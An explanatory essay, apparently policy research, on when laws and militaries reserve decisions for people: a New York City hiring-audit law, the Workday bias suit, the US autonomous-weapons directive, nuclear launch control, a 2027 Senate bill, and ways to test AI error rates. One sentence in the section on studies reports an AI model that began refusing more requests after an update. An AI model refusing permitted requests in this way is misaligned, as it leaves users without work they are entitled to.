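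EU employers don't yet have to follow the act's high-risk rules for hiring, including those on oversight. The rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't require a person to make the decision or set a maximum level of bias. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but the employer generally doesn't have to provide one.

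The law covers software that is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The city's rules say this happens when an employer does one of the following with a simplified output such as a score or ranking:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives its score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and the CV and interview 35% each, so it can say that the law doesn't apply. Few recruiters weigh evidence this precisely, so an employer can describe its process in whichever way suits it. The percentages also don't show the order in which an employer uses the evidence. If it uses the score alone to choose whom to interview, the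 score fully determines which applicants are rejected at that stage, even if its stated weight is 30%.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, during the law's first months. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

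The 95% figure doesn't measure how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample was also limited mostly to employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether missing disclosures violate the law.

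The employers' replies suggest that the definition mattered a lot. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such software elsewhere but avoided using it for jobs in the city. Another posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Several told applicants that they didn't rely *solely* on software, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

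The published audits compared how often the software selected or gave high scores to people in different groups. Only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. But employers have a reason to hold back bad results, because publishing them could help someone sue. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

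The city has done little to settle who is covered. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. The website AI Audits USA reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

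Under Local Law 144, an employer can avoid an audit by giving people more influence over its decisions, or by claiming that it has. The law was meant to expose biased software, and a person's involvement doesn't make the software less biased. A definition based on what the software does, like the Commission's definition for ranking tools, would be harder to evade.

### Discrimination law and Workday

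California and Illinois regulate AI in hiring, but their rules generally don't require a person to make the decision. American discrimination law applies to hiring whether a person or software decides. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has required them to give notice when they use AI for these decisions.

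The most important American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. They allege that its tools scored, ranked and sometimes automatically rejected applicants in ways that disadvantaged older people, disabled people and some racial groups. This is a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

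In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), the judge found that sorting and ranking applicants was a unified policy and that the rankings could count as a hiring recommendation. The applicants had applied to different employers, many of which presumably had their own recruiters. At that stage, the judge considered these differences less important than the software the applicants had in common.

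Workday has continued to contest the case. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. The employment lawyer Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order in March changed little.

In a more significant ruling in June 2026, the court let most of the disputed claims go ahead, including claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, according to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable if the employer using its software wasn't. The court disagreed, because under California law a company that acts as an employer's agent can be directly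 liable for its own discrimination.

The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. If the plaintiffs win, Workday could be responsible for a ranking even if a recruiter made the final choice. The reasoning would differ from that in the SCHUFA case, but in both cases a company that produces scores could not avoid responsibility just because a customer acted on them.

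Private lawsuits like this one matter more than they did a few years ago. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory.

### Promises about the final decision

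Organizations that publish principles on AI in selection often promise to keep people in charge without saying at which stage. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), whose members choose medical students and train doctors, recommends in *Incorporate Human Judgment* that AI "complement and enhance, not replace" human decision-making. It also recommends involving people "from end-to-end", but its examples are mostly stages in building the software, such as defining the problem, choosing the data and designing the interface. Under the ICO's test, none of that work would count as human involvement in the decision about a particular applicant.

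Employers can promise that people will make the final hiring decision without changing much about how they hire. They make few offers and each one matters to them, so they are unlikely to automate that stage anyway. Software can still make most of the rejections. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software rejects 950 of them, and a panel interviews the other 50 and hires one. The panel makes the final decision, but software has made 950 of the 999 rejections.

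A more useful policy would state who reads an application before the employer rejects it, and what that person reads. An employer might promise that a recruiter will read every applicant's answers before seeing the software's score, or that software will reject people only for lacking a legally required license. A rejected applicant could at least tell from either promise whether a person was supposed to have considered her application.

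## Which decisions do militaries keep for commanders and operators?

Armed forces keep fewer individual decisions for people than courts or insurers do, because combat can leave little time to decide. A ship's crew under missile attack may have a minute or less, and for decades navies have let some defensive guns fire without anyone approving each shot. Militaries rely more on decisions that commanders and officials make in advance about which weapon to use, where, for how long and against what.

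The best-known rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version under the same title in January 2023. A 2026 order calls for another rewrite, but several bills introduced in Congress that year borrow heavily from the 2023 text.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon by what it can do once someone has activated it:

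| Class | What the weapon does after activation | Nearest common term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, with no such provision for stopping it | Neither |

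The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon only has to select the targets. The weapon itself may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to her, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles also belong to this class, even if nobody can call them back after launch, as long as the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the missile will find only the chosen target.

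### What "appropriate" judgment requires

Both versions require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version prohibits autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, although people often take the wording to mean that American policy requires one.

The sentence is about design, so it requires only that a weapon allow human judgment. It names commanders as well as operators, and a commander may exercise her judgment hours before an attack. It also refers to the use of force in general, not to each target. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area for twenty minutes, knowing what it will attack there, may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment without seeing any of the targets.

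The US government defended this reading in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. That is reasonable for a directive that covers everything from guided missiles to ship defenses, but an outsider can't easily tell when a level of judgment would be inappropriate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

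The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander and operator intended, and the 2023 version adds a limit on the area. If the weapon can't do this, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People who authorize or operate the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

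### Who has to approve a weapon

Under the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

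Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the results of those tests, the operators' training and the final legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

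Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, which gives manufacturers a reason to have an operator select the targets. Adding an operator changes a weapon more than adding a recruiter who clicks through rejections changes a hiring system, because the weapon has to wait for the operator's selection. The 2023 version closes a loophole by requiring review for weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes.

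The two versions differ most in their exceptions:

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapons that skip review | Local defense of crewed bases and vehicles, as long as the weapon doesn't select people as targets | Local defense against "materiel" targets, now including networked defenses and the protection of uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start selecting its own targets | No separate rule |
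| Urgent waiver | The three reviewing officials may request one, but it can't cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request one, with no stated exception for the legal review |

The missing rule on lost communications matters less than it seems, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would be an autonomous weapon and would need review anyway. The waiver has also changed less than its wording suggests, because another paragraph of the 2023 version, which the waiver doesn't mention, still requires a legal review of every such weapon.

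In 2012, the exemption for defensive weapons covered those protecting bases and vehicles with people in them. Since 2023, a supervised autonomous weapon can also skip the review when it protects a drone boat with nobody aboard. The original exemption was justified by the need to protect lives, but in this case the weapon may save only the boat.

Neither version bans weapons that select people as targets, but such weapons lose the defensive exemption and must go through senior review. The limit to materiel, which means equipment, also doesn't protect people inside that equipment, such as the crew of a tank or fighter aircraft.

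### A swarm and twelve tanks

An operator watching twelve tanks drive along a road might send a swarm of drones to destroy them. If the drones can attack only that formation, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because the directive lists a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group.

The tanks then scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones have tracked each tank since launch, they can still limit their attack to the vehicles the operator chose. If they have lost the tanks and search for any vehicle of the same model, they are choosing targets themselves. Under the 2023 version, a particular model of tank is not a specific target group, so a swarm designed to search this way would be autonomous. The 2012 version didn't define "specific target group", so a manufacturer could more easily have argued that such a swarm wasn't autonomous.

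The danger grows quickly with the length of the flight. A tank that moves at speed *v* for time *t* can end up anywhere in a circle with an area of

*A* = π(*vt*)².

At 30 kilometers per hour, a tank can travel 2.5 kilometers in five minutes, so the drones have to search about 20 square kilometers. After fifteen minutes, the area is about 177 square kilometers. If there is one unrelated tank of the same model for every 50 square kilometers, the smaller area would contain 0.4 of them on average and the larger one 3.5. Some of these tanks could belong to an ally or to a crew trying to surrender.

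Under the directive, a drone swarm that can no longer carry out the operator's intention has to stop or request further input. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't send a request, so it has to stop. Commanders will dislike this, because jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting drones that can act alone.

They can avoid the problem by getting the swarm approved as an autonomous weapon. The commander would then judge whether to release drones that attack every tank of that model within a certain area and time. In an empty desert where only the enemy drives such tanks, she may know enough to make that decision well. She probably doesn't know enough if the tanks have scattered into villages or both armies drive the same Soviet-designed model.

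The example also shows how much the classification depends on design and intent. An engineer could program the same drone and camera to follow one vehicle or to look for similar ones. An inspector would need to examine the software and test it with moving targets to find out which.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those officials approved. A military that retrains a drone's vision system every week will have to decide each time whether the change is substantial.

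### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed vehicles. The cyber exclusion has become more important as AI systems have learned to find and exploit software flaws with little help. A program that chooses its own targets on an enemy network could disable a power station that also supplies a hospital, and the program would need no approval under the directive.

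The 2023 version also explicitly excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, so the directive doesn't cover a program that analyzes satellite images and phone records at headquarters and proposes a list of people or buildings to strike. An officer approves the list, and a pilot may then drop an ordinary guided bomb, which doesn't need senior review either. Israel's use of such software to produce target lists in Gaza is the best-known example. The law of war and a military's rules of engagement still apply to the strike, but no senior official has to check in advance how often the software is wrong.

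The directive covers software that identifies and ranks targets when it is part of a weapon. The same program could therefore be covered in a drone but exempt on an analyst's computer, where it might do more harm because it can supply targets to every weapon the military has.

### Time and unintended engagements

Four considerations recur in rules on autonomous weapons: whether an attack is lawful, who is responsible for it, how much time there is, and how likely the weapon is to hit something it shouldn't. In Directive 3000.09, the last two determine most of what people must do.

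The exemption for local defense exists because operators may not have time to approve every shot. It covers only attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in such numbers that they could overwhelm the defenders. If a ship detects a missile 27 kilometers away, approaching at 300 meters per second, the crew has 90 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator who has to approve every shot has nine seconds for each, and the gun needs some of that time to aim and fire.

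The risk of hitting the wrong thing explains most of the other rules, including the tests, the limits on time and area, and the preference for materiel targets. The directive calls this an "unintended engagement" and includes unacceptable civilian harm in the definition, so a strike on the intended target can still count as one. The 2023 version adds that reducing this risk to an acceptable level doesn't mean never engaging targets.

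Supervised defenses can still be dangerous, even though they are exempt from the senior review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the crews. A British inquiry found that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. The soldiers could have held their fire, but they had very little time to discover the mistake.

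The law of war applies to every attack but gives little guidance on which steps must be left to people. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A soldier with a rifle has the same duties. Deciding whether harm is excessive takes a value judgment, so a commander has good reason to know where a weapon will go and who lives there, but that doesn't establish whether she has to approve each target.

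Responsibility distinguishes the classes even less, because commanders remain responsible for all of them. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 version incorporates, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Neither version bases its rules on the dignity of the people a weapon might kill.

### Britain, Australia and the Red Cross

Britain's wording is close to the American wording. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. "Involvement" sounds weaker than the American "judgment", since someone can be involved in a decision without making it. However, the policy applies the requirement throughout a weapon's life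 and opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement.

In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks, Australia described a layered "system of control", from legal review and design to training, rules of engagement and evaluation after an attack, rather than choosing one moment when a person must decide. This is probably the most accurate description of how armed forces control weapons in practice. The approach is also the hardest to enforce, because the people responsible for each layer can rely on another layer to catch mistakes. If designers assume that commanders will restrict where a drone flies, and commanders assume that the designers have made it safe anywhere, a village may be left without either protection.

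Many campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularized in 2013. "Control" is a stricter standard than "judgment", because it suggests that a person can direct what happens as well as think about it beforehand. But "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate", and a government could describe almost any existing weapon as under meaningful control.

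The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, made the idea more specific in 2021. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and on any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and allowing armed forces to use them only where no civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off in time.

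Under the ICRC's proposals, the swarm could attack tanks in the desert but could not follow them into a village. The commander would have to decide, under the American directive, whether the village made the attack unlawful or too risky. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting software decide that a person should die, and better accuracy alone would not remove that objection.

The proposed ban on targeting people would prevent a soldier guarding a base at night from using a gun that fires automatically at anyone who climbs the fence, even though the gun might make the soldier safer. But the gun would have to recognize people who were surrendering, wounded or lost, because the law of war protects them, and intentions are much harder to recognize than tanks.

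### Launching a nuclear weapon

Governments have reserved nuclear launch for people more clearly than any other decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not use that phrase for conventional weapons.

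Time pressure on its own would favor automating nuclear launch decisions too. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and after detection and briefings a president might have only a few minutes to respond. Navies automate their defensive guns because of similar pressure. But a gun that fires at a false alarm usually wastes ammunition, while a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more.

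Nobody can measure the error rate of an AI system that decides whether to launch a nuclear retaliation, because there are no past nuclear exchanges to test it on. Simulations could test it only on situations that people have thought of. Even a perfect record in simulations wouldn't settle whether a country should retaliate at all, which is one of the gravest value judgments a government could face.

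The promise covers more than the final order to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. His judgment came before any decision to launch, so a rule that reserved only the launch for people would have allowed software to do his job and report an attack to the country's leaders.

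In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting in Peru. This was a significant step for two countries that agree on little about nuclear arms. However, it was narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it didn't cover the information leading up to the decision, and it gave neither country a way to check that the other was complying.

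Xi discussed AI with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control".

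Bessent's version would apply to far more decisions than the 2024 statement. If "involved" meant approving each shot, the United States would have to change how it defends its ships. If it meant only switching the system on, almost any weapon would be allowed. Without a text, neither country can hold the other to either meaning, so the 2024 statement remains firmer.

### The Senate's 2027 defense bill

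Congress could turn much of the directive into law, which the Pentagon couldn't then rewrite by itself. The U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a draft of the annual defense authorization act, contains a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force". The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June. The section largely follows a Democratic bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft.

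The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content by listing features that weapons must have. According to the Arms Control Association, a weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets

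A stop button and a log are easy to inspect, but the button is of little use to an operator who lacks the time or information to know when to press it. The list also leaves unclear how to treat a drone that has lost its radio link to jamming. Operators can't supervise such a drone, so Congress would need to specify whether allowing supervision at launch is enough.

None of these features requires a person to approve each target. The committee largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its bill also includes a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed".

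The draft would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository may be the most useful part, because near misses are more common than disasters and could show sooner which situations cause a weapon to make errors. But this would work only if units report incidents that embarrass them. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

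The draft would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, as members of both parties proposed in 2023. This would write into law the part of the nuclear promise that hardly anyone disputes. The draft would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision draws on his bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee's text therefore requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". That wording makes it harder to blame the software after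 an attack, but it doesn't by itself give anyone more influence over the attack.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is meant to connect responsibility with control. For each engagement or class of engagements, the military would have to name a commander who is accountable however much the AI contributed and who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general in charge of a whole region, who would know less about a particular attack than the captain who ordered it.

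Schiff's bill also defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive does. The directive covers weapons that select *and* engage targets on their own, whereas the bill covers those that identify, select *or* engage them. A fire-and-forget missile engages its target without further help, so it would arguably count as autonomous under the bill even though a pilot chose the target. The bill also covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets, but it still seems to exclude software that isn't part of a weapon.

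The bill would bring back the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could attack only targets an operator had already selected. But the wording appears to let the operator select a general class in advance, such as all tanks of one model. The scattered swarm could then keep searching for targets to attack without a radio link, unless another provision prevented it, such as the bill's required limits on time and area.

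Disputes that have little to do with AI have held up the Senate committee's draft. On July 14 the Senate voted 50–46 to move toward debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats blocked it because of the war in Iran. The House passed its own version 216–212 on July 22 and attached a contested bill on voter identification.

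By September 18 the House and Senate were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to the watchdog group POGO. The Senate could enter those talks with only its committee's draft. The sections on human judgment, incident reports and nuclear launch could therefore change or disappear before a final vote. Until Congress enacts them, the Pentagon can still change its own directive.

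## How can one test whether a rule matches AI's errors?

Few rules that reserve judgments for people come with a plan for finding out where AI errs. The near-miss reports in the Senate's draft defense bill are an exception. Without such a plan, it is hard to tell whether a rule reserves the cases people decide better and delegates the cases AI decides better. A rule that doesn't may still be right for reasons unrelated to error, such as dignity, but then preventing mistakes is a poor argument for it.

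### Comparing three decision-makers

To measure fit, a tester sorts cases into types and estimates the expected loss for each type, which is the average harm from mistakes. For a type *x*, there are three losses to compare:

- *H*(*x*), if a person decides alone
- *A*(*x*), if AI decides alone
- *B*(*x*), if a person decides with AI's help

The organization should reserve the type for a person when

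min(*H*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) < *A*(*x*).

A rule that reserves exactly these types fits perfectly. The extra loss from any other rule measures how badly it fits. The tester can also include staff time and delay in each loss.

Different kinds of mistakes may need different weights. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) consider judges who either release a defendant on a promise to return or demand cash bail. They define expected loss as the share of defendants who are released and then cause trouble, plus *w* times the share who face bail needlessly. Choosing *w* is a value judgment about how many needless bail orders are as bad as one new crime.

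The weight given to each kind of mistake can change which arrangement is best. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a dermatologist and a program that each judge 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. If the clinic does a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer, it makes more mistakes in total but misses fewer cancers. Most of the extra mistakes are unnecessary biopsies, which are minor.

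A person with AI's help is not guaranteed to do best. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules for combining two forecasts, such as "follow whoever is more confident." They assumed that both forecasters are calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Even with calibrated forecasters, any rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same one will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two. A tester therefore has to measure *B*(*x*) and can't work it out from the other two losses.

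### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, an agency decides 1,000 cases. In the 800 routine ones, people err 6% of the time and AI 3%. In the 200 unusual ones, people err 15% of the time and AI 30%. The agency also classes 300 of the cases as high-stakes, of which 240 are routine and 60 unusual.

| Rule | Cases people decide | Errors | Loss if high-stakes errors count tenfold |
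|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve everything | 1,000 | 78 | 288.6 |
| Delegate everything | 0 | 84 | 310.8 |
| Reserve the unusual cases | 200 | 54 | 199.8 |
| Reserve the high-stakes cases | 300 | 82.2 | 292.8 |

Reserving the high-stakes cases for people barely helps. People make 23.4 errors in those 300 cases, and AI would have made 25.2. The rule gives staff 240 routine cases that AI decides better and leaves AI with 140 unusual cases that it decides badly. The four rules rank in the same order even if each high-stakes error counts as ten.

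The result depends on the high-stakes cases having the same mix of routine and unusual cases as the rest. If the high-stakes cases were instead all 200 unusual cases and 100 routine ones, reserving them would produce only 57 errors. A rule based on stakes can therefore match AI's errors well, but only where high-stakes cases tend to be the kind that AI gets wrong.

The agency also has to decide whether to show its staff the AI's answer. If seeing it led them to accept some wrong answers, and their error rate in the 200 unusual cases rose from 15% to 20%, they would make 40 errors instead of 30. It would then be better to let them decide those cases alone.

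### Outcomes nobody sees

A real agency has to estimate these error rates from past cases, but it can often learn the outcome only when it decided one way. A court that jails a defendant, for example, never learns what he would have done if free. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that uses bail as an example, gave this problem its name. Wei (2020) adds in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that a lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. Refusals, which many rules reserve for people, are therefore often the hardest decisions to check.

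Testing AI only on cases with known outcomes can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge notices something worrying about 40 of them in court and jails them. Of the 60 she releases, 6 (10%) miss their court date. If 16 of the other 40 would have missed theirs, the true rate for defendants with this record is 22%. Software trained on the released defendants would estimate 10% and might recommend releasing everyone. A test on released defendants would seem to confirm that estimate.

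Ben-Michael and colleagues get around part of the problem by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, judges release 700 people who stay out of trouble, and with it they release 720. Chance aside, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. When judges saw the recommendation, they must therefore have demanded bail needlessly from 20 fewer people. The researchers can work this out without knowing the total number of needless bail orders.

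This method measures the difference between *B*(*x*) and *H*(*x*), but it can't measure exactly how AI would do alone. Judges never released some of the people AI would have released, so those people's outcomes are missing and the researchers can only calculate a range for AI's performance. The range tends to be narrow if judges and AI usually agree. A reservation rule depends on comparing AI alone with a person, and the missing outcomes make that comparison the hardest.

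One cautious policy in the paper lets AI override a judge only where the AI would do better even at the unfavorable end of the range. This protects defendants from an untested system, but it also leaves decisions to people wherever there is little evidence, including where people decide badly.

### What counts as the right answer

Some outcomes are visible but only approximate what the tester wants to know. Courts can count new arrests more easily than new crimes, but arrests also depend on where the police patrol. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns about estimating patients' need for care from the cost of their care. A sick person who can't get to a doctor costs very little. If AI learns to predict arrests or costs, a test that uses the same measure will give it a good score even when it misjudges crime or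 the need for care.

Tests of an AI's accuracy often treat a human expert's judgment as the right answer. If a radiologist's reading is the standard, every disagreement counts as the AI's error, and the AI can at best equal her. The trial of the eye-screening system IDx-DR compared it with expert readers, so some of its apparent misses could have been the experts' mistakes. Debevoise & Plimpton similarly complains that rules on human review tend to imply that the person is right whenever she and the machine disagree. A biopsy or the patient's later health would be a fairer benchmark, when available.

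Some decisions, such as who deserves a job interview, may have no agreed right answer. A tester can measure whether AI gives similar applicants similar scores, or how often it agrees with a panel of recruiters, but neither is an error rate. People have to settle what a good decision would be before anyone can test whether a rule matches AI's errors.

### Rare disasters and shared mistakes

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that an average error rate can look good even if a few of the errors are terrible. Ordinary tests are too small to find such errors. If a disaster has probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 tests is about 5%. So 10,000 tests without a disaster can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of 300 disasters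 per million decisions.

Testers can learn more by scoring how close each case came to disaster and using the scores to estimate how often worse cases will occur. But according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), these estimates tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of case that the test lacked. This is a serious weakness for a reservation rule, since strange cases are a common reason for wanting a person to decide. Few judges or doctors have faced a test of 10,000 cases either, so the same uncertainty applies to them.

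Comparing error rates case by case also misses the harm from shared mistakes. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of the good applicants who apply to all three will be rejected by all of them. If the employers use the same model in the same way, that share could be 10%. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each organization but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts.

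Asking for more AI opinions may not help much. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. Models from different companies can also err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

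Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether such agreement is excessive depends on the baseline and the choice of models and questions. The objection is fair, since some questions are hard for everyone and people trained at the same medical schools also share mistakes. For a reservation rule, the useful baseline is how often the people who would otherwise decide make the same mistake.

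### Models that change before the study ends

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had studied how AI affects people's performance. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If this happened during a three-month trial, the results could be an average of two different systems. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends.

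Even a well-run study can be out of date by the time it is published. A tester can quickly update *A*(*x*) by running a new model on saved cases with known answers, as long as those cases haven't leaked into its training data. Updating *B*(*x*) takes new participants and possibly months of work, so the estimate for people working with AI will often be the oldest of the three. The new participants will probably also have more experience with AI than the previous group, so a change in the result may be due to the people as well as the model.

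### Learning to defer

Software can also choose, case by case, which decisions to reserve for people. In learning to defer, developers train a system to hand a person the cases that it is likely to get wrong and the person is more likely to get right. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, describes a model that can answer yes, answer no or pass the case to a person. Its developers train it to make the combined decisions accurate, both its own and the person's.

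Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the ideal rule is to pass a case to a person who is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its reading of an X-ray. It should pass the X-ray to a radiologist who reads 80% of similar images correctly, but not to one who reads 60% correctly. Simpler systems hand over every case the model is unsure about, even if the person would do worse.

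Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of an expert's past decisions to train one component to answer and another to decide whether to defer to the expert. According to *Who Should Predict?* (2023), the training data is expensive because it must include the right answers as well as the expert's. For bail decisions, the data would again lack outcomes for defendants who were jailed.

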